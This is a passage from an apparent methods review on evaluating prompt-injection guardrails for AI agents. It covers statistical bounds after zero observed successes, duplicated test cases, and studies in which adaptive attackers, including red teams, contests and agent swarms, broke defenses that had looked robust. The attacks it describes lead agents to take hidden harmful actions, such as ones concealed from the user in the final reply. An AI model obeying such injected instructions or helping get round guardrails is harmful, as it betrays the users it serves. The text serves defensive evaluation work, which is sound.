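Winkler and colleagues think that the bound ignores useful knowledge. Before seeing the 167 patients, a doctor might reasonably expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and almost certainly less than five times as risky. Combining that expectation with the clean record gives a 95% limit of 0.11%, far below the plain bound of 1.8%. This works for contrast agents because doctors have long experience with a similar product. We have much less experience with guardrails, and the example of Quincozes and colleagues below suggests that a realistic starting expectation would often raise the limit. The plain bound is a reasonable default as long as readers don't treat it as a best estimate.

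### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The formula above is one-sided, so it assigns the whole 5% chance of error to the true rate being higher than the limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) use the two-sided version. They tested whether guard models notice when someone asks a robot to do an ordinary task for a harmful reason. One guard, WildGuard, flagged none of 51 instructions that only implied the harm, and they note that its true rate could still be up to 7%. The one-sided bound would be 5.7%. Here the zero is the guard's recall, so 7% is the best case, in which WildGuard catches about one such instruction in fourteen.

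*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports 0 successes in 2,000 Agent Security Bench attacks on a system in which a trusted program outside the model carries out approved actions. The paper gives a two-sided interval of 0 to 0.18% for the attack success rate. The one-sided upper bound is 0.15%.

The one-sided bound and the two-sided interval are both legitimate. Security teams mostly want to know how high the attack success rate could be, which favours the one-sided bound, but a paper has to state which it uses. Otherwise, a guardrail reported with a one-sided bound will look better than an equally good one reported with a two-sided interval, because its upper limit will be about a fifth lower.

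### Why "0.00 ± 0.00" says nothing about uncertainty

Many papers report the average ASR and its standard deviation over three runs, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices). If no attack succeeds in any run, the table shows 0.00 ± 0.00. The second zero means that the three runs had the same ASR. The table would show the same result for a test with two attacks as for one with 2,000, although the upper bounds on ASR are 78% and 0.15%.

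More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. The usual standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n with the observed rate as p, is zero whenever the observed rate is zero. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the observed results, so if the observed results contain no successes, the new samples won't either. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory, has several such results. One is an attack success rate of 0.0 ± 0.0 against GPT-5.4 with an optimised protective prompt, where the ± is a 95% bootstrap interval.

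Dinu and Zeba (2026) warn in *CORTEX* that an interval of zero width is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty". They also report a Wilson interval, a standard approximation that still has some width after zero successes. Its upper limit is then 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.19% for 2,000 tests. Karne and Balaji use the bootstrap for most of their rates, but where a guard flagged nothing, they print no interval and give the 7% in a note.

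### What counts as one test

The formula needs the number of independent tests. The number of runs in a paper is often much larger, because evaluators run the same attack several times, try it on several models or include many versions of it.

Running the same attack again adds little information if it nearly always ends the same way. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model with an injected tool call and estimated that an attacker using the best family of attacks succeeds about half the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed in 99.8% of cases. For an attacker who resends one prompt, the estimate drops to 93.6%, because some prompts keep failing. This correlation between runs also makes zero successes weaker evidence that a guardrail works. If a guardrail stops an attack once, it will probably stop the same attack the next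 eleven times, and those eleven runs provide very little evidence about other attacks.

Repeating the test on other models has a similar problem. Ma and Schmid ran the same 2,000 attacks against the same guardrail on five model versions and found no successes on any of them. This shows that the first result didn't depend on one model, but it doesn't lower the bound to the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give. Even the 2,000 attacks must share many components, since Agent Security Bench has only 10 scenarios. If all the attacks within a scenario succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 26%.

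Near-duplicate attacks are harder to spot because their texts differ. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found that both mostly reworded a few strategies. One tool collected 7,132 successful attack texts and the other 4,282. A language model described how each text worked, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the strategies explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. The score for the smaller collection levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for the larger one stopped improving early on.

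He and colleagues also trained agents to resist each collection, then attacked them with three methods not used in training. The agent trained on the larger collection was weaker in three of four comparisons. The widest gap was 19 successful attacks against 11 on 40 tasks, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls a small test. Simple attacks had also already worked on those 40 tasks. But the counts alone are a reason to be cautious about claims that a guardrail stopped "thousands of attacks". If those attacks came from a tool like these, the guardrail may have faced only a handful of strategies.

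The choice of unit can change the bound enormously. The first version of AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks with 27 attacker's goals to make 629 pairs. Suppose an evaluator wraps every goal in the same attack template and sees no successes:

| What the evaluator treats as one test | Number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of user task and attacker's goal | 629 | 0.48% |
| User task | 97 | 3.0% |
| Attacker's goal | 27 | 10.5% |
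| Attack template | 1 | 95% |

Which row applies depends on what determines whether an attack succeeds. If the guardrail is a classifier that reacts to the template's wording, all 629 pairs may amount to one test of whether it recognises that template. If the guardrail instead checks payments against a policy, the outcome depends on the attacker's goals and hardly at all on the wording.

### Counting cases instead of runs

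The evaluator can fix this by analysing cases instead of runs. A case is one distinct attack on one task, however many times it is run. The evaluator averages the runs within each case, then averages across cases, and estimates the uncertainty from how much the case averages vary. Dinu and Zeba point out that averaging by case can also change the ASR when some cases have more runs than others. If one attack fails in all 98 of its runs and another succeeds in both of its runs, the ASR is 2% across runs and 50% across cases.

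After zero successes, the calculation is simpler because the evaluator only has to enter the number of cases into the formula. This gives an upper bound on the share of new cases in which at least one run would succeed, given the same number of runs per case. The success rate per run can't be higher than that share, so the same bound applies to it, however similar the runs within a case are.

This is cautious, since repeated runs usually add some information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per case, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. The result equals the number of runs when ρ = 0 and the number of cases when ρ = 1. A test in which every run has the same outcome gives no estimate of ρ, so anyone who wants to count the repeated runs as extra evidence has to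 estimate ρ from other data.

The other solution is to draw new cases for every run. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) did this in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, which tests how often agents choose a suitable tool from a registry that outsiders can add to. Each of 1,000 trials drew a new user request and a new ten-round sequence of added tools. The agent's choice in one round affected the next, so they scored all ten rounds together as one success or failure. In the two hardest tests, the upper bound on the agent's rate of suitable choices was about 20%. Because every trial was a separate draw from a stated distribution, the formula applies without correction, but the result holds only for requests and tools from that distribution.

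### From 0 of 228 to 23 of 42

Quincozes, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guard?*, show how much can go wrong in a test that reports zero successful attacks, and they published enough detail for others to trace the problems. They compared an agent interface without a guardrail to three guarded versions. The first used fixed rules, such as blocking forbidden file types and private network addresses. The second used a language model as a Minimizer and Sanitizer, following the design of Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The third, a hybrid, applied the fixed rules first, and a router then called the language model only if the content matched certain suspicious patterns.

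The development test had 19 attacks and 4 harmless cases involving files, web addresses and tables. The team ran every case twice with each of six guard models, which gave 228 attack runs per version. They then froze the code and prompts, recorded digital fingerprints of the files, and wrote 42 new attacks, three variants of each of the 14 attack types. This second test used four of the guard models, with three runs each where a language model was involved.

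| Guardrail | Development runs with a successful attack | Average ASR on new cases | New cases with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 of 228 | 100% | 42 of 42 |
| Fixed rules | 36 of 228 | 54.76% | 23 of 42 |
| Language model | 121 of 228 | 50.60% | 32 of 42 |
| Hybrid | 0 of 228 | 54.76% | 23 of 42 |

The upper bound on the hybrid's attack success rate is 1.3% if the 228 runs are treated as independent, but 14.6% if only the 19 cases are counted. In the rows that involve no language model, each case just repeats the same result twelve times, so 204 of 228 is 17 attacks out of 19, and 36 of 228 is 3 out of 19.

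The language-model row suggests how much information repeated runs add when outcomes vary. On the new cases, attacks succeeded in 255 of 504 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 46% to 55%. Quincozes and colleagues resampled whole cases instead and got 38.7% to 62.7%, which is about what 67 independent runs would give. With the same correlation, the hybrid's 228 development runs would count as about 30 independent runs, giving an upper bound of 9.5%. The hybrid relies more on fixed rules, so its runs were probably more alike, and 19 is the safer count of independent runs to use.

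Far more of the new attacks succeeded than either bound predicted. At a true rate of 14.6%, about 6 of the 42 would have succeeded, but 23 did. The hybrid failed on exactly the same cases as the fixed rules because its router never called the language model in 744 runs. The team had written the router's patterns alongside the 19 development attacks, and none of the new variants matched those patterns. Quincozes and colleagues recommend logging which layer inspected each item, and such a log would show immediately that the language model was never called.

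The language-model guardrail had a different fault: it was fail-open, and its answer was malformed in 33 of its 744 runs. Leaving those runs out lowers its ASR from 50.60% (255 of 504) to 47.13% (222 of 471), so all 33 errors occurred on attacks, and all 33 attacks succeeded. None of the 240 harmless runs produced an error, which suggests that something in the attacks made malformed answers more likely. Quincozes and colleagues are right to keep the errors in the headline figure, because an attacker benefits as much from a guardrail that breaks as from one that is fooled. A fail-closed version would have had an ASR of 44% (222 of 504).

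The development test was also a poor guide to choosing a guard model. The two GPT-OSS models had the lowest attack success rates in development, at 36.8% each, and the highest on the new cases, at 59.5% and 61.9%. Llama 3.3 70B went from 47.4% in development to 38.1% on the new cases, the lowest rate there.

The study is small, covering three tools and one model provider, and the same team wrote both sets of attacks. Another team's attacks might have produced an ASR above or below 54.76%. But the new attacks belonged to the same 14 types as the old ones, so the guardrail failed under fairly mild conditions.

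### No interval covers a new kind of attack

A confidence bound applies only to cases from the same source as the tests. Adding more tests from that source tightens the bound but doesn't make it any more relevant to cases from elsewhere.

This also applies to agents without guardrails. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares selected cases from existing benchmarks with newly generated ones that vary the context of the attack. An undefended agent running GPT-4o mini had an ASR of 0% on the old cases and 45% on the new. The published percentages for the old cases are all multiples of five, which would fit a set of about 20, and zero successes in 20 gives an upper bound of 13.9%, still far below 45%. The two sets differ in their tasks, attacker's goals and rules for success, and it isn't clear which difference mattered most, but the 0% was a poor guide to how the agent would do on the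 new cases.

The same happened to CaMeL and PromptArmor, which had ASRs of 0.00% and 0.47% in the AgentDojo figures in the first section. On the generated cases with GPT-4o mini, their ASRs were 5% and 12.5%. The two tests used different agent models as well as different attacks, but a bound calculated from the AgentDojo results would not have allowed for either change.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by sampling from more sources, for example by holding back whole families of attacks during development and testing the guardrail on those. If the guardrail stops every attack in 5 held-back families, and those 5 are a random sample of families, the upper bound on the share of new families that would get through is 45%. That bound is discouraging, but it is much closer to what a buyer wants to know.

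### Successes that the judge missed

The bound so far applies to the rate of recorded successes. If the judge recognises only some of the true ones, the true rate can be higher by a corresponding factor:

upper bound on the true ASR = upper bound on the recorded ASR / judge's recall

After 0 successes in 2,000 tests, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.15% if the judge detects every successful attack. The bound rises to 0.19% if the judge detects 80% of them, and to 0.75% if it detects 20%, as in the earlier example of a judge that misses the same attacks as the guardrail. False alarms don't affect these bounds because the judge raised none.

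The judge's recall can't be measured from a test with no recorded successes. One approach is to use AgentDojo's option to run the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it, and check whether the judge counts the completed task as a success. The zero-event formula applies here too, so a judge that recognises 50 out of 50 known successes may still miss up to 5.8% of such cases. It may miss a larger share of the attacks that beat the guardrail if they look different from the known examples.

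### What happens without the guardrail

An ASR of zero is only evidence for a guardrail if attacks succeed without it. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists ten small open models that faced 94 injection prompts with no defense. Six of them had no successful attacks at all. Any guardrail tested on those six models would have scored a perfect zero, including one that did nothing. (The other four had rates between 31% and 71%. Such a sharp break between the two groups is unusual enough that the labels deserve a second look.)

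As models improve, low attack success rates are becoming more common even without a guardrail. GPT-5's rate was at most 0.2% on the earlier benchmarks that Abdelnabi and colleagues used for comparison. At a rate of 0.2%, an unguarded agent would have a 28% chance of resisting every attack in 629 independent tests.

Attacks that fail without the guardrail provide evidence about the agent, but not about what the guardrail adds. To measure that, evaluators should run every attack with and without the guardrail, and put only the attacks that succeed without it into the formula. If 1,000 attacks have an ASR of 5% without the guardrail, about 50 of them test it. Stopping all 50 gives a bound of 5.8% on the share of working attacks that get past the guardrail, while the bound for the agent and guardrail together is still 0.3%. For the hybrid of Quincozes and colleagues, 17 of the 19 development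 attacks worked without protection, so the bound on the share of working attacks that get past it was 16.2%.

By this standard, Ma and Schmid's ASR of zero for SecureClaw is strong evidence. The same agent without SecureClaw had an ASR of 91.65%, so about 1,833 of the 2,000 attacks would have succeeded without it. Some of that 91.65% may come from the fault that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in how the benchmark offers its attack tools. Faramesh, another system in Ma and Schmid's comparison, also had an ASR of zero on the same attacks, but it completed 3.7% of the user tasks, compared with 88.9% for SecureClaw.

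*AutoDojo* (2026) reports a much less impressive zero. It tested the classifier PIGuard on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without PIGuard, a fixed attack already had an ASR below 10% against this agent. PIGuard lowered the ASR to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated by AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time against the guarded agent, more often than the fixed attack did against the unguarded one.

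Small samples can make an ineffective defense appear to work. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tested a protective instruction in the prompt at six attack levels, with 24 runs per level with the instruction and 24 without it. At two levels, no attacks succeeded with the instruction and one succeeded without it. At a third level, two attacks succeeded with the instruction and none without it. Over all levels, attacks succeeded in 18 of 144 runs with the instruction and 20 of 144 without it, which is no detectable difference. A report that mentioned only the two levels with zero successes would suggest that the instruction worked.

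### From one attempt to many

Even a success rate of 0.15% per attempt matters, because anyone with the user's email address can make a thousand attempts. By the formula for repeated attempts, such an attacker has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. If the judge recognises only 80% of successes, that chance rises to 85%.

For a test with no successes, the two formulas combine into one. After n clean tests, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is:

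1 − 0.05^(k/n)

When k equals n, this is 95%. A guardrail that stopped 2,000 attacks out of 2,000 could still have a 95% chance of letting through at least one of the next 2,000. This is the worst case that the test leaves open, and the true risk may be far lower. The formula also assumes that every attempt is a new draw from the same source as the test cases. An attacker who resends a single failed email is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and one who learns which attacks come closest to working is more likely to.

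The same formula gives how many tests are needed for a given level of risk. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58,400 independent tests without a success. That is more than ninety times the number of pairs in the original AgentDojo, and far more distinct attacks than most research teams could write. Evidence that a risk is this small will have to come partly from how the guardrail works, such as an argument that no text the agent reads can change which payments the policy allows.

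## Does the result hold against attackers who adapt?

Most reports of zero successful attacks come from tests with static attacks, which are fixed texts that aren't tailored to the guardrail under test. An adaptive attacker watches how the guarded system responds and revises the text until it works or the attempts run out. When researchers have let the attacker adapt, success rates near zero have often risen to between 30% and more than 90%, although a few defenses have held up in the tests so far.

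### Why the strongest attacker sets the rate

Suppose a guardrail stops 999 of every 1,000 ways to word the instruction hidden in the December bill. A test that draws wordings at random will give an ASR of about 0.1%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can put it in every bill and succeed nearly every time. The average over attack texts can therefore be far below the success rate of an attacker who searches for a wording that works.

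An adaptive attacker can reuse any static text that works, so the adaptive success rate is at least as high as that of the best static attack. No test can establish a maximum for the adaptive rate, because an upper confidence bound covers only attacks from the same source as the test cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) concludes that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust and can only show that evaluators tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

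Evaluations should state the attacker's budget, even for the strongest attacker, since with enough attempts someone may get past almost any guardrail. The budget includes the number of queries to the guarded system, what the attacker learns from each one, what the attacker knows about the guardrail beforehand, and the computing power or human effort available. Nasr and colleagues would leave computing power unrestricted because they want to know whether a defense works at all, and they give little credit to one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. A company that can cut off a sender after ten suspicious emails also wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed within ten attempts. Evaluators can answer both questions by reporting the success rate at several budgets.

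### What happened when attackers adapted

CAISI tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite and tested them on the rest. The strongest standard attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11%, and the strongest new one reached 81%.

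The final test used held-out tasks, so the new attacks can't have depended on quirks of the tasks they were tuned on. They also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which suggests attackers don't need to know the victim's set-up in detail. The test had no guardrail, so the 81% reflects the model's own resistance.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Google DeepMind. Attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, tested in 1,799 prompts, succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to resist such attacks. The team then tuned new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The best one succeeded in 53.6% of held-out conversations when the agent handled email and 94.6% when it handled a calendar. The team writes that it would have overestimated the model's robustness without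 this second test. A highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to produce.

The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding success), gradient methods (which need access to a model's internals) and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They chose the attack they thought most promising for each defense and checked the successful attacks by hand.

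| Kind of defense | Defense | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training the model | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
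| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Static attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. The contest participants did even better than the software. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. (Several hundred people trying the same scenario is itself a large budget.)

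Only the last two groups in the table are guardrails in the sense of checks outside the agent's model. The software attacking the detectors had an advantage, because it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally wouldn't see that score, though they could practise on a downloaded copy of an open detector. Because the 12 tests used different benchmarks, the rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

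Results for PIGuard show how much an adaptive ASR depends on the test. *AutoDojo* gave its attacker only feedback that any outsider could see, which was whether the attack had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, PIGuard's ASR rose from 0% under static attacks to 28.0% under adaptive ones, compared with the 71% in the table. The two tests also used different agents, so the feedback may explain only part of the gap.

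The average rise can be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on a small open model and counted only the most successful attack on each. The average attack success rate was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. This comparison probably overstates the effect of adaptation, because the researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had chosen as vulnerable.

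### When the adaptive attack is too weak

An adaptive test reported in a paper can fail to find a guardrail's weakness. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that generates attack templates, scores them by how often they succeed and builds on the best. With GPT-4.1 as the guard model, PromptArmor's attack success rate was 0.00% on AgentDojo's standard attacks and 0.34% on the five best adaptive templates.

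The search against PromptArmor seems to have gone badly, because it produced templates that were weaker even against the unguarded agent. They succeeded against that agent only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates tuned against it directly. PromptArmor blocked nearly everything, which may have left the search tool with too few successes to learn from.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues later attacked both PromptArmor and their own Sanitizer in three stages, using AgentDojo's Slack suite. They began with an existing AgentDojo attack. Where it failed, they tried seven new templates that rely on deception instead of obvious commands. Where those failed, a language model that knew about the guardrail revised the attack over ten rounds, using the results of earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of all cases that each stage added.

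| Guardrail | Existing attack | New templates | Adaptive attack | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

Most of the 75.5% attack success rate against PromptArmor comes from the new templates, which were fixed before the test began. The rise from its earlier near-zero result is therefore due more to the narrowness of the standard attacks than to the power of step-by-step adaptation. The templates left only 28% of the cases for the adaptive stage, which broke an eighth of them. Against the Sanitizer, the templates left 87.5% of the cases, and the adaptive stage broke a fifth of them.

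The comparison between the two guardrails is less reliable than either total. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built both the Sanitizer and the attacks, and they could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results, so their copy of it may be weaker than the original. The Sanitizer's result is harder to discount, because three attacks in ten got through even though they had good reason to want it to do well.

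Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than non-adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried three automated attacks on eight defenses. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks tuned against the defended model succeeded less often than attacks tuned against the undefended one. The researchers suspect that these defenses gave poor feedback to the automated search for attacks but were still easy to beat by other means, a problem already seen in image recognition.

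In the worst case, the adaptive search never gets started. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tried an optimizer that learns from its successful attacks, but for most combinations of model and defense it had none to learn from. *RAISED* treats this as a failed optimization run rather than an adaptive ASR of zero, and limits its claims to static attacks.

Evaluators can catch most of these problems with three checks. First, they can take attacks tuned on the unguarded agent, run them on the guarded one, and report whichever attack does best overall. Second, they can confirm that the adaptive attack works when the guardrail is off. Third, they can check whether the success rate rises as the attacker gets more queries. If it stays at zero throughout, either the guardrail is very good or the attack search is broken, and a human red team may be able to tell which.

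### What several hundred people could do

Public competitions supply the human effort that most research teams can't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in the final reply.

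The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low partly because the denominator includes every attempt, as in the email contest of Abdelnabi and colleagues. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The results are much worse when counted by scenario. About 60 of 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but they were spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

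The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model. Participants weren't running out of ideas when the contest ended, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successful attacks.

The competition also shows why a library of old attacks can be a poor test. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks against every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Evaluators who replay attacks from weak systems on a strong one will get a low ASR, even if the strong system is vulnerable to attacks made for it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because they show what dedicated attackers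 can find in models that already withstand the known static attacks.

Attackers in the contest had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation in advance and knowing exactly which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn. A few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes, so another group of 464 might have produced different rates. Like CAISI's earlier test, the contest measured models without separate guardrails.

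### Plotting success against the attacker's budget

A single ASR hides how hard the attacker had to work. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreaks, measures success within a fixed number of queries to the target. With a budget of B queries per case, the rate is:

ASR@B = cases with at least one success in the first B queries / all cases

Plotting ASR@B for every B up to the maximum gives a curve that never falls. A security team can use it to find the rate at the number of attempts its own system would allow. If the curve has levelled off by the maximum B, more attempts of the same kind would add little, but if it is still climbing, the test stopped too early to show how high the rate goes.

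*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an automated adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The ASR was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured ASR is close to this after ten attempts but well below it after a hundred, because cases differ in difficulty, as in CAISI's repeated attempts. A reader who saw only the 4.7%, or only the competition's 0.5%, would have a very different impression of the model.

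The largest recent test of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026). In each attack, 16 AI agents worked together, sharing notes and seeing one another's best results. Each agent could query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries. The test had 100 scenarios. The table shows the ASR when the agents ran Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

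| Target model | ASR within 150 queries | ASR within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust target. Attackers broke it in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. If the chance of a break per query had stayed constant, the figure at 320 would have been about 26%. The attacking agents may have been learning, although with 100 scenarios the difference could be partly luck. Testing at a single query budget can also hide differences between models. The three Flash models were all broken in 90% to 99% of scenarios at 320 queries, but at 150 the two newer ones were clearly harder to break than the oldest.

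The choice of attacker mattered even more than the number of queries. When the attacking agents ran any of three older Gemini models, they broke Gemini 4 Argon in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. From this result, the zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the attack success rate, but the bound applies only to those weaker attackers. The stronger attacker broke 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of queries.

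An attacker can also apply lessons from one victim to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents with a fixed library of past strategies reached 66% attack success within 150 queries. Agents that started with an empty library and added to it after each success reached 95%. A per-case budget therefore understates the effort behind later cases, which build on work done in earlier ones.

These results don't directly measure harm to users. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant log someone's vital signs, so the targets couldn't rely on recognising a dangerous request. They also switched off the protections outside the model. In a smaller test, they left those protections on, chose Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and used AgentDojo's mostly malicious goals. The swarm, now running GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, compared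 with 2 of 80 for an existing open-source attack. The low rate can't be attributed to the guardrails, because the goals, the attacking model and the budget also changed.

Budget curves from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a budget curve depends on the attack generator and the judge as well as the target. It recommends reporting both the per-attempt and cumulative success rates with confidence intervals, along with a measure of how varied the attempts were and the rule for stopping after a success.

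### Defenses that held up

The best evidence that a guardrail can withstand an adaptive attacker concerns Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. In *AutoDojo*, five defenses had kept the static ASR close to zero on a GPT-4o mini agent, and Progent was the only one that the adaptive attacks didn't weaken. Rewording an attack helps against a classifier because it judges the text, but Progent's engine judges the call, so the attacker has to reach the goal through calls that the policy already allows or get the policy changed.

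Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at Progent's most obvious weak point, the language model that writes its policy and can widen it during a task in response to what the agent reads. The agent ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites. Combined with the original number of attacker goals, these tasks give 160 cases.

| Suite | Cases | No guardrail, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
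|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 72 | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 40 | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 48 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of the suites | | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The average ASR with Progent was slightly lower under the adaptive attack than under the standard one. Progent's developers had tried their own attacks on the same component, using GPT-4o, and reported ASRs of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

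The test is too limited to show that Progent withstands adaptive attackers in general. It used one attack, written by hand, with no automated search or human red team to improve it. The Workspace cases cannot show whether Progent helps, because no attack succeeded there even without it, which leaves 112 cases for the comparison. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases at a setting that removes most of the randomness.

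A more serious problem is that Narisetty and colleagues never ran the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent. They think the changes aimed at the policy model may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent, and they acknowledge that the 2.6% could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong guardrail. They also say that an attack using only permitted tools would test Progent's design hardest, but they didn't try one, although some of AgentDojo's cases allow it. Under the standard attack, Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%.

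Training can also hold up against adaptive attacks, at least in small tests. He and colleagues trained two models to check whether each action follows from the user's task, using a deliberately varied set of attacks. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time on either model, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75%. Those averages are consistent with 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs, with each of the six attacks tried on 40 cases. Any one attack could then have succeeded at most three times in 40, which would still allow a true success rate of up to 18%.

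In Google DeepMind's tests, a simple prompt warning the model not to reveal private information worked surprisingly well. With the warning, the strongest attack on the calendar task succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. On the specially trained Gemini 2.5, the warning lowered the success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want the agent to share private information with someone they trust.

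These cases make it wrong to assume that attackers who adapt will beat an untested guardrail 90% of the time. There is also a plausible reason why fixed policies would be harder to beat, which the training results and the warning lack. But in the tests described here, no policy engine faced anything like the 500 participants in Nasr and colleagues' study or the 320-query swarm.

### What static tests are still good for

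A common reply is that most attackers aren't researchers with reinforcement learning and a budget for graphics processors. Many will copy an attack text from the internet and send it to thousands of people, and a guardrail that stops those texts prevents damage. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They broke every detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, as one layer among several.

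The reply is right about the value of such guardrails, but it is less convincing as a defense of static benchmarks. A benchmark measures protection against copied attacks only if it contains the attacks that people copy, and many guardrail papers still use AgentDojo's templates from 2024. In the public competition, one participant submitted a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once an attack like that circulates, people with no skill can use it. A static test therefore has to be updated with the attacks that skilled attackers have recently found, even if it is meant to measure protection against everyone else.

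The gap between skilled and unskilled attackers may also be narrowing, because anyone with access to a strong model can use some of its hacking skill. In the swarm study, the strongest attacker was the model that scored highest on a separate test of hacking ability. For now, an opportunist can't simply download the best tools, because most researchers withhold their attack software for fear of misuse.

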